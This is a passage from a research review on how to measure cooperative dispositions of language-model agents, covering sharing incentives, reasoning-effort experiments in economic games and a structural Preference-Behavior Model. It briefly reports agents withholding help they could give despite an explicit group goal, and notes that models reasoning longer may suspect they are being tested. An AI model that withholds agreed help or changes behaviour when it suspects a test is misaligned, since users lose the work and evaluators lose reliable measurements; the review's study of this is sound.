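The researchers also tried two remedies. One was an explicit protocol under which agents were to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks when ready. The other was a $1,000 bonus to the sender for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The bonus should help more if the main problem was unwillingness, and the protocol should help more if agents didn't know what to do.

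| Model | Change in completed tasks with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +99% | +75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +64% | +20% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which fits the idea that it could help but often chose not to. But GPT-5 Mini and o3-mini, which the automation experiment had also classed as unwilling, gained more from the protocol. The protocol doesn't separate unwillingness from inability well, because it directly orders agents to share and also advises them on asking and submitting.

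The bonus didn't affect willingness alone either. With it, o3's reported response rate rose from 60.1% to 68.6%. The share of ready tasks it submitted rose more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus paid nothing extra for submitting them. The bonus may have shifted o3 from bargaining to routine exchange, leaving it fewer negotiations to track.

A selfish agent could have reason to bargain in this setting, because sending a piece doesn't directly change the sender's revenue, but holding it back might persuade another agent to trade. The prompt also displayed every agent's revenue, which may have encouraged competition. Hiding these revenues raised GPT-5 Mini's output by 49% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. But the change also removed public system messages and the agents' notes from earlier rounds, so competition may not be the reason for either effect.

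Since the prompt explicitly set a group goal, failing to share could also be poor instruction-following. An agent might disregard the goal, forget it in a long prompt or give more weight to the tasks labeled as its own. Similarly, a model that shares everything may be obedient without any tendency to help unasked.

A smaller experiment could separate these possibilities. One agent, with no tasks of its own to submit, would receive the same requests from scripted teammates throughout. A correct reply would earn money for the agent in one version and for a teammate in the other, and each version would run with and without the group goal. If the agent answers reliably when it earns the money but not when a teammate does, it is able to help but unwilling. If adding the group goal closes that gap, the agent follows instructions to cooperate but shows little disposition to cooperate without them.

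## What happens to cooperation when the same model reasons for longer?

Two versions of a task may differ in difficulty in ways the researcher didn't intend. Another approach keeps the task the same and changes how much the agent reasons. Many current models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they reason before answering without changing their weights, the numbers they learned in training. If a model cooperates less at high effort than at low effort, a difference in training can't be the reason.

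Most studies compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. These models differ in training as well as in how long they reason, and training could alter a model's disposition. Such studies, including de Melo and colleagues' comparison of model generations, therefore can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

Changing a model's effort setting is a cleaner test, though imperfect. Developers train some models to answer both with and without thinking, so turning thinking on may bring out habits the model learned for that mode. Raising effort from low to high while thinking stays on avoids most of this problem.

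### Predictions

The table shows how cooperation should change as effort rises, under three explanations of why an agent cooperates.

| Explanation | One-shot dilemma | Repeated game above the threshold | Allocation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is selfish and calculates what pays | Falls | Rises | No change |
| The agent cares about others | Little change | Little change | Little change |
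| Reasoning makes the agent focus on its own payoff | Falls | Stays high if partners reciprocate | Falls |

A selfish agent needs almost no reasoning to see that giving points away leaves it with fewer, so reasoning for longer shouldn't change what it does in an allocation task. The task is therefore useful for distinguishing the first explanation from the third.

The prediction for an agent that cares about its partner's points assumes that the agent already acts reliably on its preferences. If extra reasoning reduces random errors, the agent's cooperation in the one-shot dilemma could rise or fall, depending on how much it values those points.

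In repeated games, the predicted effect of longer reasoning on cooperation depends on the partner. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that always cooperates, so more reasoning should lower cooperation with such a partner, even when another round is very likely. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a small reasoning model play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies and told it only that another round was likely. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

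### Does extra effort add skill?

Cooperation that stays the same at every effort level is evidence of disposition only if the extra effort made the agent more skilled. In some tasks it clearly does. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash agents that shared a goal, so willingness to cooperate wasn't in question. Over 216 episodes per setting, teams succeeded in 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking mostly helped teams act in time, cutting timeouts from 75 to 41, while wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

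Longer reasoning can also make an agent's judgment worse. In Das and Dube's games against tit-for-tat, the model often finished its reasoning with the wrong idea of its partner's strategy. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier and then abandoned it.

Longer reasoning seems to add very little to recent models' skill in simple games. The newer models tested by de Melo and colleagues cooperated throughout the harmony game, unlike the older ones. The team then reduced the newer models' thinking to a minimum and ran the game once per model in each of 18 conditions. Across 1,080 decisions, the only defection was a deliberate one by Claude. GPT-5.2's explanations became slightly less accurate, and it once described cooperation as weakly dominant when it is strictly dominant, but its choices stayed correct. The newer models' advantage therefore came mostly from training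 rather than from longer thinking during the game.

The team didn't lower the effort in the prisoner's dilemma, but its main experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort in half of the runs and at maximum effort in the other half. Claude cooperated in the last round of all 90 runs with generous partners, 45 at each setting. This is what we would expect if Claude is disposed to reciprocate, but also if the extra effort made no difference to its understanding of such a simple game.

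### One-shot games

The best-known evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation comes from Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They gave eight model versions six one-shot games, with 100 trials of each. The prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or put them into a pool that doubled. The table shows the results for the three cooperation games. Each pair lists the non-reasoning version first.

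| Pair | Same weights? | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | No | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | No | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | No | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Yes | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

The large drops in cooperation in the dilemmas all come from comparing separately trained models. When only the thinking setting changed, Claude's defections rose from zero to four in 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, and from one to seven in the public goods game. If thinking made no difference, all four defections in the prisoner's dilemma would still occur under the same setting about 12% of the time.

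When Claude reasoned for longer, its gift in the dictator game fell by about a fifth, which is far too much to be chance, while its behavior in the dilemmas hardly changed. If the longer reasoning had its effect through better calculation, the dilemmas should have changed more than the dictator game. A modest loss of concern for others could explain both results, because giving points away in the dictator game generally takes more concern than cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma.

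Thinking may instead have replaced one remembered answer with another. Three of the four reasoning versions gave between 28% and 32%, close to the 28% average for people in published experiments. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 also gave nearly the same amount every time, whereas people's gifts vary widely.

The other three games measured how willing Claude was to give up points to punish selfish behavior. With thinking on, Claude punished less when it was the victim but more when a stranger was, and it demanded a larger share in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Thinking didn't simply make Claude more selfish, because giving up 6 points to penalize someone who robbed a stranger earns the punisher nothing in a one-shot game.

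Li and Shirado also held the weights fixed in a second experiment, prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps before playing the public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and most of the drop came by five or six. But the prompts changed more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a goal the game's instructions didn't mention. In another condition, the researchers showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect and respond again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%. This request may have led the model to change its answer by implying that the first one was wrong. Since the first answer was nearly always to cooperate, almost any change would be toward defection.

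### Repeated games

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, much as in the one-shot game, and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if players expect at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1's defection wasn't necessarily a mistake.

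In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more. In groups with two of each model, overall cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. The models differ in training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it illustrates a problem for any study of effort in repeated games. If a researcher raises every player's effort at once, each agent's partners change too, and its cooperation rate will partly reflect theirs.

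In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that option. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared within the group. Punishing another member cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. These models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

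The same study also ran o3-mini at three effort levels, and there the effect went the other way.

| Effort | Runs | Average contribution | Contributions of 15 or more | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 5 | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 1 | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

As reasoning effort increased, o3-mini agents contributed more but earned less. Selfish agents that became better at anticipating punishment should also contribute more, but they should earn more too. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens a round that each would have received if nobody had contributed, as punishments became more common relative to rewards. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed amount of around 10 tokens, which looks like a habit of giving half. At high effort, most contributions were either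 large or very small.

The high-effort figures come from one run in which all seven agents reacted to one another, so they are little more than a single observation. Even so, they show that the difference between o1-mini and ordinary models can't be assumed to come from longer reasoning.

*The Memory Curse* provides evidence against the calculation account. In its repeated games, another round was very likely to follow each one, and the prompts told models to aim for long-term rewards, so a skilled selfish agent had good reason to cooperate. Yet in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more of the game's history. The decline was generally slower when the researchers removed step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have undermined cooperation, whereas the calculation account predicts that reasoning would sustain it in these games.

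One reason may be that the models focused on the past in their reasoning. A single defection stayed in the visible history for many rounds, and models that stopped cooperating wrote less about future rewards. To test this, the researchers trained a Mistral model on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With the longest history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which weren't in the training examples. The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral could have simply learned to cooperate.

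### Effort and similar partners

Kundu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, at four levels of reasoning effort. They told the model how similar its partner was to it, from 0% to 100%. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as Gemini with probability *s* and otherwise defects. The expected payoff is then 2*s* for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is above one half.

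At high effort, Gemini followed this rule closely, switching sharply from defection to cooperation at around 50% similarity. At low effort, it switched more gradually. Extra reasoning appears to raise cooperation just above 50% and lower it just below, and an average over all similarity levels could hide both effects. This is the clearest sign in these studies that more effort improves calculation.

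The pattern wasn't perfectly regular, since the switch was most gradual at low effort, not with reasoning off. However, the researchers also changed the prompt in the reasoning-off condition to ask only for a decision. Each rate comes from ten samples, too few to distinguish 70% from 90% with any confidence. The prompt told Gemini to maximize its own points, so the experiment shows how effort affects the pursuit of a selfish goal and can't show how much Gemini cares about its partner.

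### Why other studies found little difference

Several studies from 2026 found that reasoning had little effect on cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in one-shot games, with or without reasoning. Kumar and colleagues found that thinking variants played only 0.029 further from the group's optimum on a scale from 0 to 1, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning capability did. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents could gossip about one another in an open-ended donation game, DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated nearly 100% of the time in thinking mode and more than 90% in ordinary mode.

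Much of the conflict comes from differences in how often the models cooperated before reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 95% of Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, which left little room for reasoning to raise their rates. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3% of its prisoner's dilemmas, so the drop to 0% for DeepSeek-R1 looks trivial, although the same two models differed by 21 percentage points in the dictator game. The Gemini models in *CoopEval* were already at the minimum cooperation rate before reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was near the maximum in the gossip study.

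The prompts help explain the floor in cooperation. *CoopEval* told models to maximize their own points, while Li and Shirado gave them no goal. Newer models may also recognize a dominant option without thinking at length, as they did in the harmony game, which leaves fewer mistakes for longer reasoning to correct.

The choice of games matters too. Kumar and colleagues estimated a single effect of thinking across six varied games, so opposite effects in different games could have canceled out.

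### What else effort can change

More reasoning may make a model follow instructions more closely. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will accept a loss to avoid driving over animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. For GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 5.4% and 60.9%. Without the instruction, the rate was already above 90% with reasoning on, so it had little room to rise, and turning reasoning off raised it by at most 8 points.

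If effort has the same effect on an instruction to maximize points, cooperation in one-shot games will fall as effort rises, whatever the model's disposition. A researcher can check this by running every effort level with and without the instruction. Leaving out the instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that reasons for longer may add a selfish goal itself, as GPT-4o did in its list of steps.

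Longer reasoning also gives a model more chance to recall textbook answers. When Gemini worked out how similar its partner had to be before it should cooperate, it sometimes used the expression (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is also the formula for the cooperation threshold in a repeated game. That expression is correct here if a dissimilar partner would cooperate, but if a dissimilar partner would defect, the correct one is (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*). With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both equal one half, so Gemini's choices can't show whether it derived the formula or remembered it. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would distinguish them, because the first expression still gives one half and the second gives one third. With those payoffs, a model that says a dissimilar partner will defect, but still defects at 40% similarity, is probably applying a remembered formula.

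A model that reasons for longer may also be more likely to suspect a test. Li and Shirado's prompt told models they were in a study, so they didn't have to work that out. Their guesses about what the study was looking for could still differ. Li and Shirado worried about this in their repeated game, and didn't announce the number of rounds partly because the models might have been trained on research about such games.

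Reading the model's reasoning can help answer these questions, but the text leaves things out. Das and Dube tested how much the reasoning drives the choice by cutting it off after each sentence and asking the model what its partner's strategy was and what move it intended to make. Across 250 games, beliefs about the partner tended to change before the intended move did. The choice typically didn't settle until 98% of the way through the reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification for a decision the model had already made. But they also found signs of ideas such as exploitation and punishment in the model's internal activity at points where the text didn't mention them.

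Explanations that a model gives alongside its answer are weaker evidence. In one version of the prompt for *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models had to state their contribution before their reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced the choice of a model without hidden reasoning. Selfish language is also an imperfect guide to results. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, only 0.3% of GPT-4.1 Mini's private reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold help, but its teams did very badly because they handled the task poorly.

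### The full experiment

None of these studies varies reasoning effort across all three kinds of task. Li and Shirado come closest by comparing Claude with thinking on and off, but they test only those two settings and include no repeated game. The o3-mini comparison covers three effort levels in a single repeated game, and Kundu and colleagues test four levels in a single one-shot game. De Melo and colleagues call for a study that varies reasoning in steps on one model.

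Such a study would run the same model at low, medium and high reasoning effort in at least four tasks: a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two repeated ones with continuation probabilities below and above the threshold, and a dictator game. Its partners would be scripted to reciprocate, so that raising the model's effort didn't also change its opponents. The study would compare first moves as well as averages, and would test strategic skill separately at each effort level to see whether the extra effort had improved the model's understanding. The payoffs should keep cooperation away from 0% and 100% at low effort, so that it can rise or fall as effort increases.

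Researchers would also need to check for answers that the model never finished. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that software had recorded these missing answers as defections, and a model is most likely to run out of space when its reasoning effort is set high.

An 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% cooperation requires about 390 independent games per setting. Four tasks at three effort levels, each with and without an instruction to maximize points, make 24 settings, or roughly 9,400 games for each model.

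## Can preferences and decision errors be estimated together?

Changing an agent's reasoning effort is meant to alter how well it pursues its values without changing those values. Researchers can try to separate the two without altering the agent by using a *structural model*, a set of equations for how values and mistakes jointly produce each choice. They fit the model to many choices to find the combination of values and mistakes that best explains them. The earlier example with concern for the partner and precision was a very small structural model. Averaging the choices into a cooperation score before fitting the model would discard details that distinguish values from mistakes, such as whether an agent stops giving once its partner can no longer return the favor.

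### From values to choices

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, proposed the Preference-Behavior Model. It assumes that an agent judges an outcome by its own money (X), its partner's money (Y), the gap between the two and an environmental result (E):

utility = (*m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *v*E)/10, with *m* + |*q*| + *v* = 1.

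Here *m*, *q* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a negative *q* means the agent likes inequality. *Altruism*, *a*, is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money. If the agent cares only about money, the earlier α equals *a*/(1 − *a*), so an agent with an altruism of one third values the partner's points half as much as its own.

The weights have to sum to 1 because doubling them all would affect choices in the same way as doubling the agent's precision.

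The next step gives each available action a value:

value = gain in utility this round + *d* × value of the best plan from the next round on.

The *discount factor*, *d*, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much the agent cares about later rounds. (The continuation probability, δ, describes the game instead.) On a fraction ω of its decisions, the agent ignores later rounds completely. In either case, its chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × value + *b*). Precision, λ, has the same role as before. The repetition bias, *b*, applies only to the action that the agent took in the previous round. Finally, the agent lapses with probability ε and picks any of its 11 actions at random. Together,

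P(action) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(planning ahead) + ωP(this round only)] + ε/11.

Suppose an agent would contribute 5 tokens 60% of the time when it plans ahead and 10% of the time when it doesn't. With ω = 0.2 and ε = 0.11, it contributes 5 tokens with probability 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.01 = 45.5%.

To fit the model, Abels and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the choices an agent made and looked for parameters that make this product large. They used Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. A low contribution could come from little concern for the partner or from a failure to look ahead. If the data don't distinguish between these explanations, the plausible ranges for both parameters stay wide.

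### Choices that tell the parameters apart

Abels and colleagues had a language model play two-player versions of the public goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games with a scripted partner. Games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received 10 tokens per round. In the shared-resource game, taking too much could make the stock collapse. The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to guess it.

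Varying the partner's rule and the number of rounds separates several explanations for the same contribution. Suppose contributing a token costs the agent 0.4 and gives its partner 0.8. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 10, that five invented agents would contribute.

| Agent | Partner with a fixed contribution | Partner that copies the agent's last move, before the final round | Same copying partner, final round |
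|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only this round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruism of 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Selfish, plans ahead, strongly repeats its last move | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Varying the payoffs makes the estimates more precise. With the copying partner, a selfish planner with discount factor *d* contributes if *d* × 0.8 > 0.4, so its choice reveals only whether *d* is above one half. Changing the cost of contributing or the size of the gift moves that threshold. Unequal starting money helps to distinguish altruism from a dislike of inequality. In some public goods games, contributions harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favored different choices.

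Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times for each model and set of instructions. The repeated runs help measure inconsistency, because an agent that reliably acts on fixed preferences should give the same answer each time.

The design can't measure high levels of altruism well in a one-round public goods game. Across the range of payoffs in the study, an agent that cares only about money changes its choice at altruism levels between about 0.01 and 0.64. Agents at 0.7 and 1 would both aim to contribute everything every time, so only their error rates could distinguish them.

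### Generous in elicitation tasks, selfish in games

The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played under 24 personas and, as a control, with no instructions about its values. Each persona described in words how much to care about one's own money, other people's money, equality and the environment. One persona gave no weight to any of these, so the estimates could be compared with target weights for the other 23.

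The same models also completed 15 elicitation tasks, which are sets of questions from economics and psychology. The tasks included the slider, dictator-style choices, and choices between keeping tokens and supporting an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers, with precision and lapses as the only sources of error.

The table compares some of the persona instructions with the average estimates.

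| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The method recovers extreme levels of altruism well in both settings but is less reliable for moderate levels. In the games, personas with a target money weight of one third averaged 0.47 and those with a target of one half averaged 0.48.

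Without a persona, all three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own in the elicitation tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Flawed measurement is unlikely to explain this difference, because when the models were given personas, the games detected the altruism in the instructions and the elicitation tasks detected the selfishness. The models' estimated concern for the environment was also much lower in the games, but the elicitation tasks may have overstated it, since they gave an average weight of 0.21 to personas whose target was zero.

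Abels and colleagues then used the elicitation estimates to predict choices in the final round of each game, where planning ahead makes no difference. In all three games, all three models made choices that earned them more money than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the estimates predicted a more balanced split but both models kept much more for themselves.

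Difficulty with planning can't explain a gap in the final round, but other differences between the tasks might. The predictions used the precision and lapse rate from the elicitation tasks, so part of the error could come from those parameters. A model may also have repeated an earlier choice in the final round. Stating the partner's exact rule may have suggested to the models that they were playing with a program. People give less to computers than to other people, so the models could have valued the recipient's payoff in an allocation task but not a program's payoff in the game.

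This is a serious problem for measuring disposition with allocation tasks, because the concern those tasks reveal may not appear in a dilemma at all.

### What carries over between games?

Within each game, the full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than simpler versions did. Predictions got worse when Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and fitted only the behavioral parameters, and also when they fitted the preferences but assumed perfect planning and almost error-free choice. Both parts therefore improve prediction. Better prediction doesn't prove that each parameter measures what its name suggests, because a model can predict well even if it counts some mistakes as preferences.

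The team next fitted the model in one game and used it, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared its predictions with those of an ideal player that followed the persona's target weights with perfect planning and a precision of 10,000. In most of the 18 combinations of AI model, source game and target game, the transferred model identified the chosen action more often than the ideal player did. The exceptions were transfers to the shared-resource game for Qwen and from that game to public goods for Muse. The collective-risk game was the best source for all three AI models.

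The transferred model also assigned higher probabilities to the actual choices than the ideal player did in every case, but the ideal player was easy to beat on this measure. At a precision of 10,000, it gives almost no chance to an action worth a tenth of a token less than the best one, so a single small deviation counts heavily against it. The transferred model also did better every time on the ranked probability score, which is less sensitive to this problem because it gives credit for predicting an action close to the chosen one.

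Abels and colleagues carried over the preferences and the behavioral parameters together, so good transfer doesn't show that the preferences are stable. A model that repeats its moves or often ignores later rounds might do so in every game, and this alone would improve the predictions. The study doesn't report transferring either set of parameters alone, which would be a simple extension. Researchers could keep the preferences from the first game and refit the rest in the second, then do the reverse. If the preferences alone predicted behavior in new scenarios better than preferences borrowed from a different persona, that would be direct evidence that they carry over.

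Comparing the preference estimates themselves comes closer to such a test. Across personas, estimates from one game correlated with estimates from another about as strongly as the target weights did, and sometimes more strongly. Elicitation estimates generally correlated less strongly, particularly for money and the environment.

Much of this consistency must come from the personas, since the model received the same instructions in both games, but the instructions probably don't explain all of it. If the estimates in each game correlated at 0.9 with the targets and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A correlation of 0.9 between the games would leave a partial correlation of (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.47 after controlling for the targets. The extra agreement could reflect the model's own values, a consistent interpretation of the persona's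 wording, or an error that affects both fits.

The control condition is more relevant to a model's default disposition. Behavior there was consistent, with altruism near zero in all three games. But with three models that all scored near zero, these results can't show whether a model that is more altruistic than others in one game is also more altruistic in another.

Even if estimated preferences alone transfer successfully between games, they could reflect a mistake. The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for misreading, so an agent that reads its partner's payoffs as its own would seem highly altruistic. If the agent made the same mistake in every game, its apparent altruism would transfer very well.

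### Wrong beliefs and missing motives

The estimates also depend on the assumption that the agent believes what the prompt says about its partner. Suppose a selfish agent faces a partner with a fixed contribution but thinks that giving a token will lead the partner to give *s* more tokens later. With the earlier payoffs, it contributes if *s* × 0.8 > 0.4, or when *s* is above one half. The fitted model sets *s* to zero, so it can explain regular contributions only with an altruism value above one third. Conversely, a selfish planner that doesn't trust a copying partner to reciprocate will contribute nothing and look as if it never plans ahead.

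Abels and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate expectations of a partner could distort the preference estimates when the partner is unknown or adaptive. These expectations seem to vary, as *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found different ones for human and synthetic opponents. Researchers could measure the expectations separately and include them when estimating preferences. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy 20 models expect a partner to be when given little information about it, then compared these expectations with the models' choices in a trust game.

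The Preference-Behavior Model's utility function depends only on final outcomes, so it has no term for rewarding a partner that cooperated or punishing one that didn't. Yet reciprocity was the best explanation for how recent Claude models behaved in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone fitting the Preference-Behavior Model to such an agent would have to attribute this pattern to something else, such as altruism, repetition or low precision.

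The estimates also depend on the Bayesian fit's priors, which favor agents that plan ahead and rarely make mistakes. When a mistake and a preference fit the data equally well, the estimate will lean toward the preference. This may have happened with the persona told to care only about the environment. Its average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in public goods and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. In the last game, the models may have followed the instruction less or misjudged how to protect the resource.

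No amount of data removes the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone doesn't uniquely determine what an agent wants and how it plans, even if we observe the agent in every environment. For example, an agent that wants its partner to do well and always chooses the best means behaves exactly like one that wants its partner to do badly and always chooses the worst means. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The Preference-Behavior Model rules out the second agent by requiring precision to be zero or more, which is a sensible assumption but doesn't come from the data.

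### Other estimates from language models' choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated preference and precision separately for 12 models. The models chose between investments with different returns and risks, answering with a single letter. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores each model uses to generate its answer, so they didn't have to infer its leanings from repeated choices.

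Models differed far more in precision than in preference. Risk aversion varied by a factor of less than four, while precision ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. When one option's utility is one unit higher than the other's, Gemma picks it 81% of the time and Llama 51%. If games produce a similar spread, raw cooperation rates will depend as much on models' precision as on their preferences.

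Buchanan and Foster also tested the assumption, shared by all these models of choice, that adding an irrelevant option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. They added a third investment that was clearly worse. On a scale where 1 means the odds stayed the same, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Many of the elicitation tasks that Abels and colleagues used offered two options, while their games offered 11 actions, so a violation of this assumption could contribute to the mismatch between the two.

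Cook and colleagues estimated guilt, envy and noise from dictator games, but as they write the model, the choices can't identify all three parameters. The probability of an offer rises toward an even split at a rate set by (2 × guilt − 1)/noise and falls beyond it at a rate set by (1 + 2 × envy)/noise, and two rates can't determine three parameters. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates amount to a guilt of 1.53, an envy of 2.09 and a noise of 0.29, but values of 0.89, 0.49 and 0.11 would give the same probability for every offer.

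This weakens their conclusion that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They put guilt at about 0.42 and envy at about 0.49 in people. Under the second set of values, Mistral's guilt would still be higher than people's, but by much less, and its envy would match theirs. Varying how much the recipient gets for each dollar the dictator gives up would solve the problem. The researchers couldn't estimate Gemma 3's parameters at all, because it always gave nothing and its answers therefore had no variation.

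Behavioral parameters may be no more stable than preferences. Cook and colleagues also estimated discount factors from a task in which models decided whether to accept a job offer or wait for a better one. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor by 0.46. A parameter that depends so much on how the task is described might not carry over to a new game either.

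Other studies estimate how well agents reason strategically. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026) uses an equilibrium in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff, and expect the same of others. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, separated reasoning ability from the effects of context in 22 models. If researchers making such an estimate assume that an agent wants only its own points, they will mistake generosity for poor reasoning, which is the reverse of mistaking an error for altruism.

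Researchers can check any of these methods by applying it to a model whose preferences are already known. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the targets closely. Researchers could also train one copy of a model to value its partner's points at a set rate and another to misread payoff tables. If the Preference-Behavior Model's altruism estimate rose for both copies, a high estimate could reflect either concern for the partner or misread payoffs.
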